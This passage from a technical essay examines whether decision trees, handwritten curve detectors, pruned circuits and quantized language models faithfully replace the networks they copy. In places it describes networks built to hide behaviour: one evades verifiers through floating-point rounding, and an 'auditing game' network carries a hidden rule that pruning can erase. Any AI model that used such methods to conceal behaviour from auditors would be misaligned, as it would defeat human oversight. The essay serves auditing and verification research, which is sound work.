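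In the worked example, a filter responds only to people who were born in the UK, were not born in the US, are unmarried and did not go to university. Nobody is born in two countries, so the program can drop the condition about the US. The shorter rule is input-output equivalent to the filter for all possible people, though not for all combinations of inputs.

Benamira and colleagues show a network for the Adult data whose rules fit into four small diagrams. The diagrams give the same output as the network and get 83.6 percent of cases right. One rule concerns whether a person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, and an auditor could find it within a minute. The researchers then edited the rules by hand and added a fifth, which raised the accuracy to 84.6 percent but meant that the rules no longer described the network.

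Most of their rule sets are larger. A compact model for the same data had 130 rules, and a model for a cancer dataset with 23,689 inputs had 9,472. When two filters' outputs are nearly always the same or nearly always opposite, the program can shorten the rule list by deleting one filter and deriving its output from the other. Unlike dropping an impossible case, this can change the model's answers. On the Adult data, applying all the simplifications lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 84.2 percent.

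Accuracy on Compas, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, stayed at 66.4 percent while the total length of the rules fell by more than half. The shortened rules are a faithful replacement by Goh's definition, even if some individual answers changed.

The restrictions on the filters reduced performance only slightly on most of these datasets. The largest drop in a classification task was on hospital records of diabetes patients, where the full-sized rule model reached 58.4 percent accuracy and an ordinary network 60.3 percent. However, the method requires training a new network. It cannot translate an existing one, which is what Olah wanted to do.

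### The same tree in 32-bit arithmetic

Schlüter's trees match the network that the mathematical formulas describe, but the network that people actually run uses rounded numbers. Suppose the two-unit example runs in the common 32-bit format and receives the input *x* = 1,000,000,000. The format can store this number exactly. At this size, however, neighbouring numbers are 64 apart, so *x* − 1 rounds back to *x*:

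```
network:   ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)   →   1,000,000,000 − 1,000,000,000   =   0
tree:      x is greater than 1     →   1
```

Here the tree matches the formula but not the running network. The gap is far larger than a difference in the last digit, since the formula's largest value is 1.

For every 32-bit input up to 16,777,216 (2<sup>24</sup>), the network and the tree give the same number. Just above that, the network's output alternates between 2 and 0, and from 33,554,432 onwards it is always 0. Whether this matters depends on which inputs can occur. If *x* is a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the two models are equivalent.

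In larger networks, rounding can also change the answer for inputs of ordinary size that lie close enough to the border between two answers. This has caused problems for verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a set. A typical property is that no small change to an image can change its label.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that contradict such proofs. They took 32 images from a dataset of handwritten digits and 32 from a dataset of colour photographs, and adjusted the brightness of each until the verifier only just certified it. They then searched the permitted range of changes for the version of each image that came closest to getting a different label, and altered that version's pixels at random by at most two ten-millionths at a time.

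They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions (the operations that apply the same small filter across an image). In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these. They searched deliberately near the border, so the share is weak evidence of how often ordinary images would be affected.

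A second experiment by Jia and Rinard is closer to the conversion into trees. When all units in a layer stay on, a verifier can save time by merging that layer with the next one into a single set of weights. The same kind of merging produces the formula at a leaf. The merged weights are equivalent to the separate layers in exact arithmetic, but computing with them gives different rounding errors. Jia and Rinard built a network that exploits this difference and found inputs that contradicted the verifier's result under all five methods.

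In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on the arithmetic in which they run, using the same kind of rounding as the example with a billion. One network recognised 98.11 percent of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. An exact tree derived on paper would agree with the 64-bit version, so if the network ran in 32 bits, the tree's output would differ from the network's on almost every image. The behaviour of other networks changed with the order of additions, and for two of these, changing the batch size was enough.

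Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers in ten set-ups, and none detected all the hidden behaviours. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network. But an auditor has to allow for deliberate alterations, and a tree that describes only the ideal network would not show this one.

A proof about the running network is possible if its arithmetic is fixed. According to Szász and colleagues, one common type of verifier becomes reliable if it uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding as the network. Batch-invariant kernels could help because they ensure that there is one definite network to compare with. Jia and Rinard instead suggest allowing only weights and signals that are multiples of a fixed step. If the steps are coarse enough, the computer can round away all the accumulated error. Truth tables have a similar advantage because the program can record what each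 filter actually outputs for all 512 input combinations, including any effects of rounding.

### Allowing a small difference

Most uses of a replacement do not require the last digits to match. People who try to prove that two networks are equivalent therefore often choose one of two looser targets. With *f* and *g* for the two models, these are:

```
epsilon-equivalence:      |f_i(x) − g_i(x)| ≤ ε  for every output i and every x in the domain
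top-answer equivalence:   f and g give their highest score to the same answer for every x in the domain
```

Neither epsilon-equivalence nor matching top answers implies the other. A difference smaller than epsilon can still reverse a near-tie, and if one model's scores are always ten times the other's, their top answers match although the scores are far apart. Top answers that match at each of several successive replacements also match between the first and last models, but epsilon-equivalence weakens over repeated replacements. If a second model is within epsilon of the first and a third is within epsilon of the second, the third may be up to twice epsilon away from the first.

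Both targets are much stricter than Goh's unchanged accuracy, because a single input in the domain can break them. In the auditing game, a replacement without the rifle rule would fail top-answer equivalence on any domain that included one affected photograph. In the 32-bit example, a small epsilon would allow differences in the last digits but not the error of 1 at a billion, which only a limit on the domain would remove.

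A program can test two ReLU networks for epsilon-equivalence by subtracting one network's output from the other's and finding the largest difference. The difference is linear in each region where no unit in either network switches on or off, so linear programming can find the largest value in that region. Schlüter's trees allow the same calculation leaf by leaf.

The difficulty is again the number of regions. If the two networks differ too much at some point, anyone who knows which units are on there can confirm it quickly. But finding the right combination of units can take time that grows exponentially with their number. The problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. It is hard even when one network always outputs zero, because the question is then whether the other ever exceeds a given bound. This is a standard verification problem,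 and Schlüter cites a 2017 proof that such problems are NP-complete. Top-answer equivalence is hard for the same reason, because one model might always answer "cat", and the question is then whether the other ever answers anything else.

What programs can handle in practice depends on the domain as much as on the network. Schlüter's comparison of predictions for men and women was an exact test of top-answer equivalence between two versions of a network with 40 hidden units, over a sizeable box of possible people. The verifier in Jia and Rinard's main experiment handled networks of several thousand units, but it checked one network rather than comparing two, and only for changes of at most 10 percent of the brightness scale around a single image. Within such a small neighbourhood most units never switch, so far fewer combinations remain. Even so, the verifier was too slow for a large set of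 images, so Jia and Rinard tested only 32 from each dataset.

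## Rewriting curve detectors by hand in an image classifier

Goh's team studied one small part of an image classifier until they believed they understood how it worked, then rewrote that part by hand. Converting a network into an exact decision tree requires no such understanding, because a program can do it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's work. Goh and Olah both helped write it, so it is probably the best guide to what they had in mind in 2019.

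The classifier was InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It was presumably the "fairly sophisticated vision model" that Goh had mentioned to Wei Dai.

### What the detectors respond to

InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions in an image, so a neuron's output is a grid of numbers. In one early layer, ten neurons respond to curved edges. Each responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, such as the top of a circle, and more weakly as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Together, the ten neurons cover most orientations. Their responses depend little on brightness, colour or texture.

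Training rewarded the network only for naming the right category, so the team had to check that these neurons detect curves and not something that often appears alongside them. Clocks, for instance, appeared in many of the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly this neuron had responded to them, and his labels matched its responses well. The researchers also drew their own curves, some of which produced responses 24 standard deviations above average.

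The drawings also showed that a barely visible change in a curve's orientation or radius could move a neuron's response by several standard deviations. A readable rule about curves is unlikely to reproduce these jumps.

### From reading the weights to writing them

A weight connects a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next, and it means little until people know what both neurons respond to. Once the team knew this for the early layers, they could follow how the network builds up a curve:

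```
pixels → edge filters → short lines → lines and early curves → curves
```

In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described the last step, in which early curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation.

Some geometry shows where the excitation has to go. The direction of a circular arc turns by *s*/*r* radians over a distance *s*, where *r* is the radius. On an arc with a radius of 20 pixels, an edge 10 pixels from the midpoint has therefore turned by half a radian, or about 29 degrees. A detector for this arc needs positive weights at that position for lines at that angle. In simplified form, the rule for the last layer is:

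```
for each orientation θ and each position p in the detector's window:
    t = direction of a curve with orientation θ where it passes through p
    give positive weights to earlier detectors that match t
    give negative weights to earlier detectors with the opposite orientation
```

Changing the angle θ rotates the whole pattern of weights, so one rule covers every detector in the family, and a reader who understands one detector largely understands the others. The whole circuit has around 50,000 weights, but similar symmetries in the earlier layers reduce what a reader has to understand by a factor of about 50.

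Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, called his handmade curve detectors a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without looking at the original code. He wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without looking at InceptionV1's weights. Copying those weights would not have shown whether he understood them. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he called being able to write weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

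### How close the copy came

Cammarata and colleagues measured how the artificial and natural neurons responded to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. They concluded that the artificial neurons "approximate" the natural ones. The artificial neurons did not handle colours and textures as well as the natural ones.

This test compares signals inside the networks, not their final answers. It is also narrow, because it uses drawn curves, the inputs for which Olah designed the copy. In photographs, one of the natural detectors is inactive at about 89 percent of positions, and a good copy would have to be inactive at the same ones. A copy that also responded to patterned fabric could do very well on drawn curves and still send false signals to every later layer.

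Goh's definition requires a different test, which is to put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 and measure the network's accuracy. A figure for this is hard to find, if one exists. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that the team did insert the neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but he gives no number and warns that image models are outside his expertise. He also lists as an open problem how much of the original performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover. Olah's slides show the natural and handwritten detectors side by side but give no accuracy figure either.

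If Nanda is right, the copy narrowly fails the definition, because "mostly" falls short of "no impact on final accuracy". It fails more clearly by Goh's other remark, that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations, because he and his co-authors reported an approximation.

Even a good accuracy figure would need something to compare it with. Ten neurons are a tiny part of a network with about 10,000, and InceptionV1 might classify most photographs correctly without them. Researchers can allow for this by also measuring the accuracy after removing the neurons:

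```
share recovered = (accuracy with copies − accuracy with neurons removed)
                  / (original accuracy − accuracy with neurons removed)
```

Suppose the original network is right 70 percent of the time, the network without the neurons 69 percent, and the network with the copies 69.8 percent. The copies then recover 80 percent of what the neurons contribute. Goh's definition uses only the loss of 0.2 points, which seems negligible partly because even copies that did nothing would lose only one point.

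The handwritten circuit is better evidence about mechanism than about outputs. It builds curves through the same kinds of intermediate steps as the original, and it works without copying the original's weights. This shows that the rule is enough to detect curves, but not that it covers everything the original neurons do. The imperfect match points to what the researchers left out. For example, the original detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to a curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team considered several explanations for this without settling on one. A replacement meant to match the original would have to include this response even if no one could explain it.

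### Curves that no single neuron detects

The ten neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two quite different directions, partly filled these gaps. In his 2020 slides, Olah asked whether networks might contain features that researchers never see because each is only a small part of many neurons.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found additional curve detectors using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's signals as a larger set of features, each of which can draw on several neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves that those detectors missed. The autoencoder split one double curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features and a third that was still double. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty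 for using many features at once, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew. She suspected that the double feature came from a flaw in the first autoencoder and was not a real part of the network.

Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and gives examples of the missing detectors without counting them. Still, it shows that the family of neurons Olah rewrote is only part of how the layer represents curves. This matters less if the handwritten neurons replace only the original ten, because the layer's other neurons still carry the missing orientations. But a program meant to replace the whole layer would lose those orientations if its author had written one rule for each neuron that looked meaningful.

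During her preparations, Gorton also checked her copy of InceptionV1, which other programmers had translated from one software library to another, against the original. She found small differences in a step that rescales the signals, and they changed the model's behaviour significantly. Even a conversion that keeps the same design and involves no interpretation therefore needs a direct comparison of outputs.

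### Pruned circuits and how to score them

Rewriting neurons by hand is slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. By 2020 they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons quite well. In 2021, the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood still had only 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) argues that larger models will require methods that find the relevant features and connections automatically.

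One such method starts with the whole network and removes whatever seems unnecessary for a particular task. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) applied it to AlexNet, an older image classifier with one output unit for each of a thousand categories. For each category, they estimated how much every weight contributes to that category's output unit, then set the weights to zero one at a time, starting with the least important.

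To decide when to stop, they introduced a measure called circuit substitution accuracy (CSA). The pruned circuit supplies the score for one category, say leopards, while the full network supplies the other 999. Then

```
CSA = share of leopard pictures labelled "leopard"
      − share of other pictures labelled "leopard"
```

Pruning can shift all of a unit's scores up or down together, so the researchers also adjusted the unit's bias to maximize CSA. They stopped pruning when CSA fell below a threshold they had chosen.

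On new pictures, the circuits scored 47.5 percent on average, compared with 52.3 percent for the unpruned network. Andrade and Konkle call them "substantially faithful" because they keep 90.9 percent of the original score. Their average sparsity was 45.3 percent, which presumably means that pruning removed that share of the connections. By Goh's definition, a loss of nearly five points is a clear failure. The test is also easier than replacing the network, since 999 of the 1,000 scores still come from the original. Pruning doesn't make the remaining weights readable either. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so a circuit with about half of them still leaves far more to explain than the curve circuit did.

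### When the replacement beats the original

In a related poster, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reported a stranger result. CSA often rose as they removed connections. At its peak it reached a median of 188 percent of the unpruned network's score, with a median of only 13.3 percent of the connections left. (Here 5 percent of the connections were enough to keep 85 percent of the score, far fewer than the other study's figures would suggest, and it isn't clear why.)

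Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. On this view, the connections that detect jaguars also lower the leopard score, so pruning them raises it. That would be a discovery about AlexNet, but it would count against the pruned circuit as a replacement, because the circuit would omit part of how AlexNet chooses between leopard and jaguar.

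The way CSA is calculated could be a less interesting explanation for the improvement. If the researchers divided each count by the number of pictures in its own group, as their wording suggests, false alarms barely lower the score. With 30 test pictures in each of a thousand categories, there are 30 leopards and 29,970 other pictures. Raising the leopard unit's bias might gain nine leopards and mislabel 300 other pictures as leopards. CSA would go up by 30 points for the leopards and down by only one for the rest. If the poster's method included the same bias adjustment, some of the improvement could have come from this. Researchers could test this by adjusting the unpruned unit's bias as well and measuring how much its score rises.

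Whatever the cause, a circuit with 188 percent of the original's score cannot be behaving like the original. If the full network recognises 40 out of 100 leopards, the circuit recognises about 75, so the two give different answers on at least 35 pictures. Taken literally, "no impact" in Goh's definition rules out gains as well as losses, though a lenient reader might accept the circuit because accuracy has not fallen. To measure faithfulness, researchers could keep the substitution but report the agreement rate instead of CSA.

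The choice of score matters a great deal in the auditing game. The altered network labels pictures of a dog and a cat together as rifles, and an auditor might prune it to a circuit for the rifle unit. If none of the pictures used to rank the weights shows both animals, connections that matter only for the hidden rule will look unimportant, so pruning is likely to remove them early. When a test picture does show both animals, the full network wrongly labels it a rifle and the pruned circuit does not. CSA would then go up because pruning had deleted the rule the auditor was trying to find.

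## Compressed networks that keep their accuracy but change their answers

Goh's definition allows researchers to round a network's weights and remove those that have no effect on accuracy. Engineers do the same to large language models to make them cheaper to run. The compressed models are no easier to interpret than the originals, but engineers defend them with the argument in Goh's definition, that a model can replace another if it scores as well. Compression is therefore a good test of how much a network's behaviour can change while its accuracy stays the same.

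Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. If these are the multiples of 0.1 from −0.8 to 0.7, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4, and a weight of 0.93 becomes 0.7, the nearest value. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits. Some methods also round the signals that pass between layers. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole rows, columns or layers. These changes affect every run, unlike the accidental rounding differences between two runs of one network.

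### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

Suppose each input has one right answer, and two models get shares *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> of the inputs right. Where both are right, they agree. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and this covers at most (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>) of the inputs. If one model is more accurate, there must also be some inputs that it gets right and the other gets wrong, and their share is at least the difference in accuracy. Together these give

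```
|a1 − a2|  ≤  disagreement rate  ≤  (1 − a1) + (1 − a2), but never more than 1
```

When two models are equally accurate, they may agree on every input, and the most they can disagree depends on their accuracy. Two models with 99 percent accuracy can disagree on up to 2 percent of inputs, two with 90 percent on up to 20 percent, and two with 50 percent on all of them. In the earlier example of ten photographs, both classifiers scored 80 percent and disagreed on four, the most that this accuracy allows.

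Goh's definition therefore becomes strict only as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Even then, a limit of 2 percent allows 20,000 of every million answers to differ.

### Counting the changed answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured how often compressed language models change their answers. They compressed chat models from two families, Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and Yi (6 and 34 billion). They used four quantization methods, two of them at both 8 and 4 bits, and tested the models on seven sets of questions. Like Goh, they describe the aim as a "drop-in replacement" for the original.

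In most comparisons, accuracy changed by less than one point, while flips reached 13.6 percent. These are five of the results on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions with four options each:

| Model | Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6b | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 0.00 | 3.62% | 5.20% |
| Llama2-13b | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.14 | 6.49% | 10.01% |
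| Llama2-70b | GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| Llama2-70b | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65% | 8.08% |
| Llama2-7b | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% | 20.93% |

The last column includes questions on which one wrong answer replaced another, which Dutta and colleagues do not count as flips. (Their appendix quotes two figures of this wider kind as flips, so anyone comparing studies should check which count is meant.)

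The compressed Yi-6b meets Goh's definition to two decimal places, although it changed its answer to more than 700 questions. Cohere's Command R+ is an even clearer case. It solved 917 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K before 8-bit quantization and 917 after, but 164 problems (12.4 percent) flipped, 82 from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right. Models write out their working on these problems, so some of the flips may have occurred because long texts ordinarily diverge between runs.

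Run-to-run rounding differences are a much weaker explanation for the changed answers on MMLU. They would also affect the comparison with 8-bit GPTQ, which changed only 0.39 percent of Llama2-70b's answers, so they can hardly account for the 8.08 percent that changed with the 4-bit version.

The limits derived above would have allowed the 4-bit Llama2-70b to change anywhere between 0.78 and 74 percent of its answers. It stayed near the bottom of this range, probably because each of its weights is still close to the original's. A replacement written by hand or trained separately doesn't have this advantage and could disagree with the original much more at the same accuracy.

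Dutta and colleagues also removed parts of Llama2-13b, which Goh's definition permits when accuracy does not fall. In one test they pruned a growing share of its weights with the Wanda method, and in another they dropped more and more of its last layers. In both tests accuracy hardly changed at first, but the number of flips rose steadily. Someone who kept removing parts of a network for as long as accuracy held up would therefore change more and more of its answers without seeing this in the accuracy score.

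### Why the losses and gains nearly cancel

Compressing a network corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. This seems odd because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the difference in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama2-70b was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change, and the 4-bit version changed 13.2 percent of them but only 5.0 percent of the right ones.

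For every 1,000 questions, the original model got about 632 right and 368 wrong. Quantization turned about 32 of the right answers into wrong ones. It also changed about 49 of the wrong answers, and half of these became right. About 80 answers changed in total, but the number of right answers fell by only eight. If the changed wrong answers had moved to the other three options at random, only a third would have become right. The share was higher presumably because the right option was often the model's second choice.

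Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the model is used for tasks much like the test. To see whether flips matter in other tasks, they had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 80 two-part prompts out of ten. Llama2-70b's grade fell from 7.43 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits, although its MMLU accuracy had dropped by less than a percentage point. But Llama2-13b's grade rose from 6.52 to 6.81 with the same 4-bit method. The researchers attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, which also makes the losses less certain.

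### Newer counts and the link to KL divergence

Several studies from 2026 repeat the finding on other models. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compressed five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. On a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, the original Teuken-7B scored 68.9 percent and a 4-bit version scored 68.7 percent, but 4.84 percent of the answers flipped.

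The effect can be much larger in very small models. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights kept its accuracy at about 6 bits per weight (49.8 percent, compared with 49.6 percent originally) but answered 15.8 percent of questions differently from an 8-bit copy. At about 4 bits, half the answers differed, but accuracy also fell to 36.8 percent, so an accuracy test would have caught the damage.

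The 8-bit copy itself differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0 percent of questions, and the paper treats this as a noise floor for its other figures. Other researchers have measured such a floor without compressing anything. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who measure the effect of compression more fairly by counting only the flips beyond those that appear when the software changes, the model restarts or the batch is different.

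Dutta and colleagues proposed reporting KL divergence alongside flips, because the two ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU. The rank correlation was 0.981, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined this link in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and she counted the positions at which its most probable next token was different. (She calls these flips too, but they need no right or wrong answer.)

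She found that the share of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A small shift in the logits changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the size of the shift, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Cutting the KL divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens.

The relation also varies between models and texts, by up to a factor of four, mainly because researchers average the KL divergence over all tokens before taking the square root. Suppose one compressed model has a KL divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has 1.0 at one token and zero at the other 99. The averages are the same, but the first model could change its choice wherever the top two tokens are nearly tied, while the second could change it at one position at most. The mathematics problems in GSM8K are closer to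 the second case, since most of their tokens are nearly certain.

Almeida Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

```
TV(p, q) = ½ × sum over all answers i of  |p_i − q_i|
```

The total variation is about 0.16 for the photograph that the original classifier called a cat with a probability of 0.67 and its replacement with 0.51. Averaged over a text, this measure was close to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. She then compared pairs of compressed copies from different models and texts whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent. The copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 10.8 percent of these pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3 percent. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, the KL divergence got the order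 wrong in 0.2 percent of pairs, so it still works for the kind of comparison Dutta and colleagues made. But a fixed limit on the KL divergence would correspond to different rates of changed tokens in different networks.

Even the share of changed tokens doesn't show how much harm the changes do. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8. The limits on disagreement still hold, because they apply to final answers, and a single changed token can ruin a calculation or make no difference to it. A comparison of language models should therefore count changes in both tokens and final answers.

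### Prediction churn

Companies that regularly retrain their models had this problem before anyone compressed a chatbot. They call it churn, and Almeida Felicio cites 2016 work on it by Milani Fard and colleagues. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes how a network's predictions can change when engineers retrain it, even if they altered little or nothing. This can be serious when they want to put a new version into an existing service without disrupting it.

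Disagreement between retrained networks has a different cause, since retraining produces new weights while compression slightly alters the old ones, but confidence seems to matter in both cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two trained networks become less likely to disagree on an input as their confidence rises.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) examines how often predictions conflict among all the models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Goh's definition accepts any model in this set that is as accurate as the original, even one trained from scratch without reference to the original.

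*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) counts only changes from right to wrong answers as harmful in a product update. It treats changes from wrong to right as ideal and changes from one wrong answer to another as benign. In a replacement meant for auditing, all three are failures, because the auditor wants to see the original model's mistakes.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes "correctness agreement", the share of inputs that both models get right. If this share is *c* and the original and compressed models have accuracies *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the losses are *a*<sub>1</sub> − *c* and the gains *a*<sub>2</sub> − *c*, so the share of flips is *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 2*c*. But correctness agreement, even combined with accuracy, also misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

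### Testing a claim of no loss

A test set is only a sample, so failing to find a statistically significant loss of accuracy does not show that there is none, though people often assume it does. Suppose that, on a test of 100 questions, a replacement gets six wrong that the original network got right, and two right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy has dropped by four points, but McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, gives a p-value of 0.29, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is too small to show whether the replacement would also be less accurate on other questions.

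McNemar's test uses only the flips to determine whether the split between losses and gains is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. Qamar and colleagues report that Kübler and colleagues used it in 2026 to measure how far compressed models had deteriorated. The test is suitable for detecting a loss of accuracy, but failing to detect one is not evidence that the models are equally accurate.

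Evidence of equality requires an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference in accuracy that would not matter in practice. The replacement passes only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. (The level is 90 percent because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for a loss and one for a gain, each with a 5 percent risk of error.) With *b* losses and *c* gains among *n* items that both models answered, the interval is

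```
difference      =  (c − b) / n
standard error  =  √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n
90% interval    =  difference ± 1.645 × standard error
```

Suppose the test has 10,000 items, and 300 flip each way. The difference in accuracy is zero and its standard error is √600 / 10,000, or about 0.245 points, so the interval is ±0.40 points. The replacement passes under a margin of 0.5 points, although 6 percent of the items flipped. With 1,000 items and 30 flips each way, the interval is ±1.27 points and the replacement fails, although the same share of items flipped.

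A larger test set therefore makes it easier for a replacement to pass, provided its losses and gains balance. Even if half of all items flipped, a little over 54,000 items would be enough to pass at the 0.5-point margin. The 8-bit Yi-6b would also pass, since its interval on the MMLU questions is about ±0.26 points. The equivalence test correctly shows that accuracy has hardly changed.

*BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), a study of quantized models that answer questions about images, contains an example of an inconclusive result. Accuracy on one test changed by −0.10 points, with an interval from −0.70 to +0.50. The loss is not significant because the interval contains zero, but the interval also contains a loss of 0.7 points. The quantized model would fail with a margin of half a point and pass with a margin of one point, so the researcher has to choose the margin in advance.

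Researchers can apply similar reasoning directly to disagreement. Suppose they draw *n* inputs at random from the domain and the two models agree on every one. If the true disagreement rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting the chance to 5 percent gives

```
(1 − r)^n = 0.05   →   r ≈ 3 / n
```

If the models agree on 1,000 inputs in a row, researchers can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on at most about 0.3 percent of the domain. With 10,000 agreements in a row, that limit falls to about 0.03 percent. The test doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can use as many unlabelled inputs as they can collect.

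Such a limit can still be too loose for a rare rule like the one in the auditing game. If one photograph in 100,000 shows both a dog and a cat, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. The two models would have to give the same answer on about 300,000 randomly chosen photographs, without exception, to bring the limit down to one in 100,000.

### Answers that are guaranteed to match

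Verification can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, present CoMPAQt, a system that detects when a quantized classifier's output might differ from the original classifier's and corrects it.

The system measures confidence as the gap between the quantized network's top two scores. For each possible answer, a program looks for the highest confidence with which the quantized network could give that answer while the original gives a different one. If the result for "cat" is 1.5, then whenever the quantized network answers "cat" with a confidence above 1.5, the original is certain to give the same answer, so the system doesn't need to run it. At 1.5 or below, the system passes the input to a version with more bits and, if that version is not confident enough either, to the original.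 If the program cannot find the exact maximum in time, it uses a higher value, which is safe but sends more inputs than necessary to the larger networks.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that this procedure returns the original network's answer for every input in the permitted range, including inputs unlike the test data. In the terms used for exact conversion, this is top-answer equivalence over the whole domain. On average, the procedure needed 3.8 times less multiplication work than the original 32-bit networks but 1.4 times more than ordinary quantized ones. Calculating the thresholds beforehand typically took about an hour or more per network, with the main calculation limited to 1.5 hours.

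The networks were small, with either two hidden layers of 50 units each or two convolutional layers followed by one ordinary layer. They classified census records, credit records or handwritten digits. Ordinary 8-bit versions made after training already agreed with the originals on 96.8 to 99.8 percent of test inputs, so the system had few answers to correct. Proving agreement was much harder. One 8-bit digit classifier agreed with its original on 98.7 percent of test images, but the threshold could certify agreement on only 14 percent of them. At 12 bits, it could certify 91 percent.

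A few wrong answers can matter when each decision affects the next. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, in which small networks chose a turn for one aircraft every second. With CoMPAQt, the aircraft always followed the same path as with the original networks. With ordinary 8-bit networks, the paths differed by an average of 72,104 feet, nearly 14 miles.

For devices with too little memory for the larger versions, the researchers offer a method that uses several low-precision networks instead, each trained separately with its own random seed. If the first is not confident enough, the next one answers. The guarantee then covers only agreement with the full-precision version of the network that answered, and that version may disagree with the original because of churn.

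The main method's guarantee is also limited, because its proof treats the original network's weights and signals as exact real numbers. Rounding in the running network could in principle produce exceptions of the kind Jia and Rinard found.

A readable replacement with the same safeguard would be useful to an auditor. In the auditing game, a replacement without the rifle rule might confidently answer "dog" for a photograph of a dog and a cat, while the altered network answers "rifle". The threshold for "dog" would have to be at least as high as that confidence, so the system would refer many ordinary photographs of dogs to the altered network. The auditor would see from these referrals not to rely on the replacement for dogs, even if no test photograph showed both animals.

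Such a safeguard would be difficult to build. CoMPAQt gets useful thresholds by limiting how far each unit in the quantized network can differ from the same unit in the original. For one credit classifier at 16 bits, leaving out these limits raised the average threshold from 0.23 to 5.54. A readable program usually has no units that match the network's. The fully connected networks in these experiments were also much smaller than InceptionV1, with at most 100 hidden units compared with about 10,000 neurons.

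## Training a decision tree to imitate a network

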